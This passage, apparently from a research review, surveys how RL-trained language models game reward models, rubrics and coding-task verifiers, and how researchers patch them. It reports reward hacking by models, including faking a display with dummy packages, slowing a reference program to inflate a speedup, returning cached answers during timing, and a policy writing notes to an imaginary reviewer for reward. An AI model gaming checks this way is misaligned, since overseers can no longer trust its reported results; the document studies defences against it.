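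The loss of variety also makes the next round of comparisons less useful. If both answers in a pair contain the hack, the choice between them gives little information about how bad the hack is. Bai and colleagues worried about this and collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

The KL penalty also gives less protection, because in each round it is measured from that round's starting point. A policy that continues through four rounds can stay fairly close to each starting point and still end up far from the original checkpoint.

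A milder case of overoptimisation may be easier to reverse. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had trained for 600 steps against a weak reward model, itself trained on 3,000 comparisons. This had opened a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between that model's score and the gold score. Without returning to an earlier checkpoint, they trained the policies for another 200 steps against reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. Under every new reward model, the gap was smaller and the gold score higher than for policies that kept the old one. With the best new reward model, the gap was 0.38 standard deviations smaller and the gold score 0.27 higher.

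These policies were in better condition than Wolf's. They had been trained with a much stronger KL penalty, and their quality had levelled off without collapsing. The new reward models were also trained on more of the original kind of data, not on the policies' latest outputs. The result suggests that a better reward can redirect an overoptimised policy that still produces reasonable answers, but it provides little evidence about one that has collapsed.

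Narrower changes to the reward were less reliable. In the same study, Wang and colleagues retrained the reward model to give less credit for headings, bullet lists and closing summaries. After 20 to 30 steps, the gap was very slightly smaller than in a control run. After 160 to 200 steps, it was 0.11 standard deviations larger, the gold score was 0.12 lower, and the answers were much longer. The policy seems to have moved to the nearest unblocked strategy. However, a follow-up compared cutting the reward for formatting with raising it by the same amount, and quality fell more after the cut in only one of three settings.

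Brief tests of patches can also be misleading. Across six such changes, those that looked best after 30 steps tended to look worst after 200. The full replacements of the reward model kept the same ranking throughout.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends refreshing the reward model every 2,000 steps with newly judged outputs. If a hack still gets through, it advises developers to go back to the last clean checkpoint, double the KL penalty, and add the hack to the reward model's examples of bad answers.

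Rewinding the policy has an advantage over penalising the hack in the current policy, because the restored policy has neither learned the hack nor practised avoiding a penalty for it. Rewinding therefore gives it no direct incentive to make the hack harder to detect. A hack that the developers never notice can still survive.

It is hard to know how far to roll the policy back. Wolf and colleagues' most robust method returns to the original checkpoint every round, so developers don't need to work out when the hacking started, but the policy has to relearn everything else. Returning to a checkpoint from just before the hack would preserve more of the training. They did not test this, although their results make it look promising if developers act early enough.

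Developers cannot identify the right checkpoint from the reward curve, but they can track how often judges prefer the policy's answers to the original checkpoint's. The guide suggests stopping if this win rate stalls for more than 200 steps while the reward keeps rising. Even then, the last checkpoint that looks clean may contain an early form of the hack.

### Updating the reward more often

Shorter rounds would give a policy less time to exploit each reward model, and some newer methods update the reward model during policy training. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a group of the policy's latest answers at every step. Unclear cases are discarded, and the reward model is trained to separate the answers it scored as good from those it scored as bad more sharply. This keeps its training data close to what the policy currently writes. But because the labels come from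 the reward model's own scores, if it wrongly gives padded answers high scores, the update may reinforce that error.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead gives the reward model information about the policy's internal activity. One reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. Overoptimised answers produced a recognisable pattern in the policy's activity, which could help the reward model give them lower scores.

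Developers can also use better judgments directly in training. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of the policy's answers with their gold models, replaced the ordinary reward with the gold score, and subtracted a penalty if the two scores differed by an unusually large amount. When they checked 20% of answers and used a small penalty, independent judge models preferred the final policy to the original 71.4% of the time. Checking 2% of answers with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without checks.

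Frequent checks are practical when a model does them. In this experiment the policy wrote about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them took about 61,000 judgments. That would be a lot of work for people to do for one training run of a small model.

### Larger models and real users

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Wolf and colleagues' study with much larger models. It is hard to say whether its results are too optimistic or too pessimistic for current systems. The study used tiny reward models, and larger ones tend to overoptimise less.

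However, the gold model they use as a simulated judge suits this method unusually well. Its standards never change, and it supplies both the training comparisons and the final score, so each round moves the reward model towards exactly what the researchers measure. Human annotators get tired and disagree, and a persuasive wrong answer can fool them. The gold model is also a neural network, so it may misjudge the strange answers of a policy that has moved far from its starting point.

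The closest thing to a large-scale test comes from Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions developed between January 2024 and September 2025, with reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter network. Conversations with each version supplied data for the next. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests. The share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project.

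These improvements continued well beyond a third round. They are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' plateau because Meta kept adding new prompts, changed other parts of the training, and introduced image generation. Besides retraining on new data, the developers changed the questions for annotators as new failures appeared. They also removed pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favour such features.

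The target was engagement, which is only a proxy for whether the characters are good for the people who talk to them. If a character keeps users chatting by flattering them, training the next reward model on those conversations could make it score flattery higher.

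## Penalties added during training: counselling and story-writing models

Retraining a reward model takes thousands of new comparisons, and the policy can keep exploiting the old model until the new one is ready. A quicker patch is to keep the reward model and subtract points for each hack as it appears. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, Afonso Baldo and colleagues, most of them at Sword Health, tried this on models that counsel patients and write stories. The penalties clearly helped. The researchers also retrained a reward model on the hacks they had found, but a new policy hacked it again.

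### How the penalties work

Baldo and colleagues call their method Dynalize. The policy is a language model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps. At each step it writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores all 512. Every five steps, another language model, the proposer, reads 32 of the latest responses with their scores. It looks for behaviour that seems to raise the score but makes the response worse, and it can add at most one new penalty each time. Each penalty is a short description of a behaviour, such as asking two or more distinct questions in one turn.

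A smaller judge model checks every response against all the active penalties. The reward is then

$$r_t(x, y) = R(x, y) - \lambda\, n_t(x, y)$$

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and n_t(x, y) is the number of penalties active at step t whose behaviour the judge finds in the response. The weight λ is 0.5 in both tasks, so a response that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties gets a reward of 0.4.

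The policy learns from each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all the responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

G is the number of responses to the prompt, here 16. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose there are only two responses. One opens with "Okay" and scores 1.4, and the other scores 1.0, so their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If a penalty for opening with "Okay" lowers the first reward to 0.9, the advantages become −0.05 and +0.05, and training favours the second response.

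A single 0.5 penalty is too weak to offset a hack that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. It also has no effect when all 16 responses contain the hack, because the average also falls by 0.5 and every advantage stays the same. The proposer therefore has to detect a hack while the policy still produces some responses without it.

The proposer can add a penalty only if it finds the behaviour in responses to at least two different prompts, and a further check discards any candidate that repeats an existing penalty. The system drops a penalty once no response in a step triggers it. Over a full run, the proposer reads about 1,300 of the 102,400 responses, so it can be a large and expensive model. The judge has to read every response, so Baldo and colleagues chose a smaller model for that role.

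### Results in both tasks

In the counselling task, the policy writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model has learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. To measure quality independently, Baldo and colleagues used MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For stories, they used a public reward model trained on human preferences and a benchmark that scores 96 stories from 0 to 100.

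| Training reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When models were trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked higher and then fell less, by 0.12 points instead of 0.32 in counselling and by 1.6 instead of 4.1 in story-writing. The penalties prevented about 60% of the decline in both. They also did better than stopping training early would have, because even the final scores with penalties were above the best scores without them.

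About half of the improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. Averaged over the last 50 steps, the penalties raised this rating by 1.14 points but clinical accuracy by only 0.19, so the policy became much less repetitive and perhaps slightly more competent.

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also judged the benchmarks, so it might have favoured a policy trained to match its preferences. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. The penalties raised the late-training average by 0.46 and 0.64 points in those models' ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. The result doesn't depend on one judge, but all three judges are language models and may share preferences that patients and clinicians lack.

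### What the policies learned to do

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The story-writing policy settled on one theme regardless of the prompt, and by the end almost all its stories contained the word "galactic". Some habits spread to the reasoning the policy writes before its response, even though the reward model never scores that reasoning directly. By the end of training, the reasoning for 59% of stories named the online forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

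Counselling replies also became longer. In one conversation, a patient agreed that irritation had taken over before they could pause. The policy trained without penalties produced a long recap of the patient's week, three suggested exercises and a question, while the policy trained with penalties produced a question about what the patient had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

Baldo and colleagues count starting a reply with "Okay" as a hack, though it is harmless in itself, because the policy did it regardless of context and the reward model, which was given one reply at a time, couldn't detect the repetition. So they also trained a policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies, and the reward model had the earlier ones as context. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell. Several of the same patterns appeared, including stacked questions.

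The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Three of the most common habits became much rarer but persisted at low rates until the end: crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler such as "Nice". Some less common habits, including heavy use of dashes and reassurance that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared within a few steps. But those penalties came after step 150, so the habits had fewer than 50 steps in which to return.

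At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 behaviours. They averaged more than four each, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with penalties. This comparison favours Dynalize, because the 20 behaviours include only those it had found and penalised.

Judging by the list of penalties, some hacks also seem to have returned in slightly different forms. Five of the 20 penalties concern unrequested explanations of symptoms or of why an exercise works, and the proposer added them at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. In story-writing, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, a reworded version at step 45, and a penalty for sentimental epilogues at step 50. This resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, although the check for duplicates may simply have let overlapping penalties through. The proposer's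 instructions may contribute to the problem, because they require descriptions narrow enough that good replies won't trigger them, and narrow penalties leave more room for slight variants of a hack.

The policy showed little sign of learning a general rule against formulaic replies, of the kind Armstrong had hoped an AI might learn. "Okay" openings spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty explicitly covered them.

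Dropping a penalty once the behaviour disappears removes the deterrent against its return. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps a record of past hacks. When a hack appears, a language model rewords the criterion that allowed it and adds a penalty, which is stronger if the hack has occurred before.

**Hacks that are hard to see.** Dynalize can respond only to behaviour that the proposer detects in a small sample. A hack that occurs in 1% of responses has only about a 4% chance of appearing in two or more of the 32 sampled responses. The proposer also has to identify the behaviour as a flaw. It could easily detect the word "galactic" recurring across stories but might miss a confident clinical claim that is subtly wrong. Baldo and colleagues tested one task at a time and say that training on many tasks together could produce more complex hacks.

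The method therefore did well on hacks that any careful reader would recognise, the kind Millidge expected automated repair to work on. Most of these hacks also belong to the mildest of the four levels in Wang and colleagues' survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where a policy exaggerates surface features that the reward happens to favour. At the highest level, a policy tampers with the tests or tools that people use to check its work.

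### Retraining the reward model on the hacks

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself, using the list of flaws and thousands of examples they had gathered through the penalties. They paired responses to the same prompt. The preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected response triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model on all of them.

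The new model's accuracy on test preferences hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

Dynalize found 15 hacks in the run with the new reward model, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some were almost the opposite of earlier hacks, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." But at least six of the 15 closely match behaviours on the first list, including stacked questions and restating the patient's words before asking anything. The retraining apparently left some known loopholes open, and the policy also found new ones.

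This shows that one round of retraining can fail even when a third of the data targets known hacks. It is weaker evidence that reward models can't be repaired, because this retraining had several flaws.

The most serious problem is that the original reward model helped to choose the preferred responses. If it gave high scores to a hack that the proposer had missed, that hack was probably common among its top-scoring responses, and the new pairs would have trained the new model to score it highly too. The rejected responses also didn't need to have high scores. If the original model had already scored the hacked response 0.5 and the clean one 1.5, training on that pair changed it little. The most useful pairs are those in which the original model scored the hacked response higher.

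The repair also relied on a judge model's verdicts, whereas iterated RLHF collects fresh judgments on the policy's newest outputs. The repair ran for only one round, and Wolf and colleagues saw improvements over about three. A fairer test would have psychologists compare the newest responses, repeat the process several times, and check directly how often each new reward model still gives a known hack the higher score. Overall test accuracy can't show this if few test pairs contain a known hack.

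Other work suggests that adding corrective pairs is a fairly weak repair. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of a good answer and a version of it with one deliberate flaw, such as a fake legal authority. On the types of flaw they targeted, fine-tuning on a few of these pairs, mixed with ordinary data, raised the rate at which reward models chose the good answer by about 7 percentage points on average. Directly editing the reward models raised it by 21 points.

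The edit works because these reward models compute their score in a simple last step. The network turns a response into a list of numbers, h, and the score is the product of h and a fixed vector of weights, w. Liu and colleagues took the pairs in which a reward model had wrongly preferred the flawed answer and calculated the average differences in h between the two answers. They then took the part of w that lay along these differences and subtracted it 1.1 to 2.5 times over, depending on the reward model, which reversed that part instead of just removing it. They had only about 160 flawed pairs to train on, far fewer than Baldo and colleagues, which may be why fine-tuning did so little. They tested the edited models on fixed pairs of answers, without training a policy to exploit the models, so the edited models may have other loopholes.

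A more active approach is to search for loopholes before the main training begins. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a reward model and an auditor network to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. This is closer to what Armstrong wanted than a list of separate penalties, since the auditor seems to have learned something different hacks have in common.

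### Rubrics can be hacked too

Many developers avoid preference reward models by writing down what they want in a rubric. A policy can hack a rubric either by fooling the judge that applies it or by exploiting what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of hacking separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, which was cheap but inaccurate, or a strong one. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's decisions. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly met according to the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%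 and did not rise.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer implied but never stated, or accepted something related to what the criterion required. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so by this measure the policy was exploiting the same loopholes more often rather than moving from one to the next. A better judge closed most of these loopholes at once.

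Even with the strong judge, training produced medical answers that did better on the rubric but worse on overall quality. The three panel members compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

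Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded too many inclusions and discouraged too few faults. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so a policy could satisfy them by writing more. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to check that claims were true or that something was absent. The evidence is a correlation from one run per condition, but it points to a real difficulty in writing rubrics. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead.

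### Rewriting the rubric during training

Penalties like those in Dynalize supply what such rubrics lack, and several research groups have added criteria to rubrics as the policy changes. *CARE* (2026) describes this as a cheaper, faster counterpart to collecting fresh human feedback in RLHF. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins, and presents this as an addition to repairs made during training.

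Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with human-written rubrics. For each prompt, a language model compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turned the differences into about eight new criteria. One aim was to catch hacks such as "self-praising", in which the policy writes that its advice is the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim.

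They support the approach with a mathematical bound. Suppose a complete rubric would contain everything people care about, and the written one contains only part of it. Let g_U be the average change to the policy under the complete rubric and g_R the change under the written one. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le S\, \lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

where S depends on how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. If two criteria are missing, with weights of 3 and 2, the error is at most 5S. Writing down the first reduces the limit to 2S. This is the optimistic view of patching in mathematical form, since every correct addition tightens the limit. But the bound assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that each new criterion really belongs in the complete rubric.

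Adding criteria during training raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The AlpacaEval score corrected for answer length rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the uncorrected gain may reflect longer answers. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt gave mixed results and lowered the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4%.

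Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used changing rubrics to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, a language model reads several reports on the same question and adds criteria that reward good features and penalise bad ones. For example, it can penalise a policy that copies retrieved text word for word to make its citations look accurate. Training with only the initial rubrics gave an average benchmark score up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The benefit is modest, but we would expect a widening gap if a fixed rubric gradually becomes outdated.

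Wang and colleagues stress in their survey that the model that writes new criteria may share the policy's blind spots. Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the policy's starting model also wrote the rubrics and did the judging. The average score rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 when stronger models did both jobs. A weak evaluator can evidently still be useful, but these scores don't show which faults it missed.

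Such blind spots are hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows in advance what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so they could identify when the policy began to exploit each one, and test whether an automated monitor could find that moment from the training logs.

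### Leaving out criteria at random

Researchers can also change a reward without identifying a hack. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfied one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, earned no reward whenever that criterion was missing.

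The mathematics suggests why this might help. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, an answer's average lead over the others shrinks by the same proportion whatever the source of the lead. The variance of the lead is

$$\operatorname{Var}(u) = f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

Here u is the answer's lead, w_k is the weight of criterion k, and δ_k is the difference between the answer's verdict on that criterion and the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If f is 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy gets a noisier signal from the answer that depends on one trick, so it may learn that trick more slowly. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition that their experiments don't establish.

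The training judge and a stronger judge both scored answers to questions from other datasets, and their scores were compared. Without dropout, the score of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak on the stronger judge's scale. With dropout of half the criteria, it fell 16.4 points. On medical questions, dropout raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, so it mainly slowed the decline that followed.

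Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved results in both subjects at every model size.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most. This did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. DR Tulu may have the same problem, because it limits the size of its rubrics by keeping the added criteria on which scores vary most. Such criteria give the policy the clearest signal about what to change, but hacking them may also earn the most reward. DR Tulu's constant supply of new criteria may offset that risk, though Shao and colleagues did not test the two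 effects separately.

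## Automated repair of coding-task verifiers

A verifier for a coding task is a program, so anyone who finds a loophole in it can edit the code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used language models both to find loopholes and to edit the code. The repairs eventually stopped every attack in the researchers' tests on tasks that shared one verifier, but many attacks still worked on tasks with separate verifiers.

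### How common the loopholes are

Zhong and colleagues began with 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, in which a model has to get something done on a computer by typing commands. They told three leading models to pass the verifiers without doing the work, and didn't show them the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A judge model separated the hacks from honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand and found no honest solutions mislabeled as hacks.

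The exact share is uncertain. A follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), uses the same 3,632 recorded hacks but reports 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The difference probably comes from how the two papers count tasks that appear in more than one collection.

Many tasks had several independent loopholes. One task requires a virtual screen so that a server can take browser screenshots at three resolutions. The models faked the screen by installing empty software packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replacing the command that reports the screen's resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. A verifier check that this command was genuine would stop the fake command but not the empty packages or the dummy process.

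### Hacker, fixer and solver

Because closing one loophole can leave others open, Zhong and colleagues search again after every repair. Their method gives three roles to language models. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than the ones they later used to test the repairs. Before starting, they drop any task that the solver can't complete honestly in four attempts. Each round then has three steps:

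1. The hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and can read notes on its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. The fixer studies the successful hack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If the fixer decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited verifier. If it passes, the system keeps the edit. If it fails, the system discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

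The loop runs for up to ten rounds, not counting rounds in which the fixer only imports patches from other tasks.

### Patches that block honest work

Without a solver, the fixer could stop every hack by rejecting every submission. Something close to this happened on KernelBench, a benchmark where the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and greater speedups earn higher rewards. To save computing time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a stored reference solution for each task.

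The task instructions recommend load_inline, a standard tool for compiling custom GPU code, but the reference solutions don't use it. While blocking hacks that inspected the running verifier, the fixer disabled a part of Python that load_inline needs. The reference solution still passed, so the system kept the patch. The final verifier rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from the two stronger models the researchers used for testing.

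The fixer caught the error once, in the eleventh round, when it tested a solution that used load_inline, found that it failed and narrowed the patch. Patches from other tasks then brought the faulty version back. After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This restored the honest pass rates to 98% and 92% without letting any of the test attacks through. The main KernelBench results include this extra repair.

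A policy trained on the unrepaired version could have earned nothing from honest work that used the recommended tool. The patch had lowered the scores for both such work and the hacks to zero, which fails the earlier condition that honest work must outscore every hack.

A real solver helps, but it shows only that at least one honest solution still passes. Zhong and colleagues used a solver model on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, and the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the model has to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference, which blocked hackers who faked a successful fit but also rejected honest solutions that had sensibly changed the quantity being optimised.

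### Reading the verifier and sharing patches

Zhong and colleagues made two additions to help a weak hacker find loopholes that a stronger model might exploit later.

The hacker could read the verifier's code for most of the run. In one KernelBench task, it learned from the code that the verifier calculated the speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submitted program's, so it could raise its score by slowing down the reference. It found the reference program in the computer's memory and made it do pointless multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this trick in 49 attempts.

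Fixers could also share patches across tasks. All KernelBench tasks use the same evaluation code, so a hacker that tampers with the timer in one task can do the same in the others. Without sharing, a hundred fixers would each have to invent the same defence. In the main run, fixers working on 45 different tasks contributed 171 updates to a common pool. The final verifier for the first task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer had written.

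### Results

The researchers tested the repaired verifiers by having Gemini 3.1 Pro attack them. In some attempts it received a description of a publicly known exploit and tried to carry it out, and in others it had to devise its own attack. It never saw the verifier's code.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, known exploits | KernelBench, own attacks | Terminal Bench, known exploits | Terminal Bench, own attacks | Terminal Bench, honest work |
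|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original verifier | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Loop with shared patches only | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Loop with verifier access only | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
| Loop with both | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

The original Terminal Bench figures combine three runs. In the main run alone, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for the model's own attacks. Some of the model's own attacks were honest solutions, because the model did not follow the instruction to cheat. After a judge model removed these, the success rate for the model's own attacks still fell, from 31.5% to 12.7%.

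On KernelBench, the researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company. Its own attacks succeeded 61% of the time against the original verifier and never against the repaired one. These tests covered a single task because all the tasks share the same verifier. Each model made only 49 attacks of its own, so even with no successes, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

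The loop was much weaker without either addition. On KernelBench, it ended after two rounds and labeled the verifier "robust" because a weak hacker had failed three times in a row. Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its own attacks, the same rate as before any repairs.

On Terminal Bench, sharing patches without verifier access seems to have made known exploits more successful. Most of these exploits replace a basic program that the verifier relies on, such as the one that runs Python. The hacker in the loop hadn't found them, so the fixer hadn't defended against them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the new checks also ran more of these basic programs, which gave the exploits more programs to replace.

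### One shared verifier or many separate ones

KernelBench improved more largely because it has one verifier for all its tasks. A hundred hackers were in effect attacking the same program, and every good patch protected all the tasks. Terminal Bench tasks share some standard code, but each has its own tests, so a patch for the virtual screen doesn't protect a task about recovering deleted files.

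Editing the verifier can't repair some Terminal Bench tasks. One requires the model to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't check whether the model overwrote the file.

The other major weakness was that the verifier ran in the same environment as the model, so the model could tamper with the programs that graded it. Zeng and colleagues fixed this before starting the repair loop by copying only the files the model was supposed to produce into a fresh environment and grading them there. They then ran up to 15 rounds of repair with GPT-5.6-Luna and tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. The table gives Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

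| Share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that passed | Known exploits | Own attacks | Attacks after reading the verifier | Honest work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original verifier | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate environment, one repair | 15.4% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Separate environment, up to 15 rounds | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

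Moving the verifier to a separate environment did more to stop known exploits than individual patches did. When the researchers ran the repair loop without this separation, 82% of known exploits still worked at the end.

Repeated repair also beat a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance. However, it cost about six times as much to run, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. It was still cheap, at about $1.45 per task.

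The patches lowered the pass rate for honest work much less than in the earlier study. Zeng and colleagues had a model review each patch, replayed a collection of known honest solutions, and then had a solver attempt the task from scratch. Without these checks, the pass rate for honest work fell to 71%.

**How hacks changed after each patch.** One KernelBench task is to find a faster way to average a large array of numbers. After three repairs, the hacker returned correct answers when the verifier checked them and zeros when it measured speed. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer too. But all the timed runs used the same input, so the hacker calculated the answer once and kept returning a stored copy. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. The hacker failed three times in a row, which ended the loop. Claude Opus 5 later found another hack, doing the calculation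 on the CPU while the verifier timed only the GPU.

Each new hack resembled the last, and a more capable model found one that the weaker model had missed, as Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy predicts. But the patches still made hacking harder overall. On Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's hacking success rate after reading the verifier fell from 96% to 77% in the first two rounds, then more slowly to 63% by the fifteenth.

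### No policy was trained on the repaired tasks

Neither study tested whether these repairs reduce reward hacking during training. The attackers were existing models that the researchers had told to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work to train a policy on the repaired tasks.

Prompted attacks may exaggerate the problem, because a policy in ordinary training isn't told to look for exploits and may learn to do the tasks honestly first. But a policy in training also gets a reward after every attempt, which these attackers did not. In the KernelBench tests, Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier, which is reasonable for an attacker that gets no feedback. A policy in training can adjust to each score, and by Millidge's information argument it can learn a great deal about the verifier from those scores.

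Three attempts per task can also miss a rare hack that a long training run would find. If a hack works in 2% of attempts, all three will fail 94% of the time, and the task will probably look secure.

For these reasons, attacks by models that can read the verifier may predict what happens in a long training run better than attacks by models that can't. After Zeng and colleagues' repairs, the three test models still succeeded in 44 to 81% of attempts on KernelBench when they could read the verifier.

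Developers already repair verifiers used in real training, but they have published little that isolates the effect of these repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long freeze on changes to the company's training tasks. The freeze began in April 2026 because new tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken instructions, and put them back only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

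In February, Anthropic also rewound a policy that had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing. It suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but it has not reported comparing the same policy trained on repaired and unrepaired tasks. Anthropic has since said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

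### Attacking learned reward models

Researchers can also run an attacker against a reward model, but deciding what counts as a hack is harder there. In a coding task, a judge can usually tell that a model installed an empty package instead of a working one, but when a reward model gives a high score to an unusual answer, the answer may be a hack or simply good.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models as a substitute for that judgment. They trained an attacker policy with the reward

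$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

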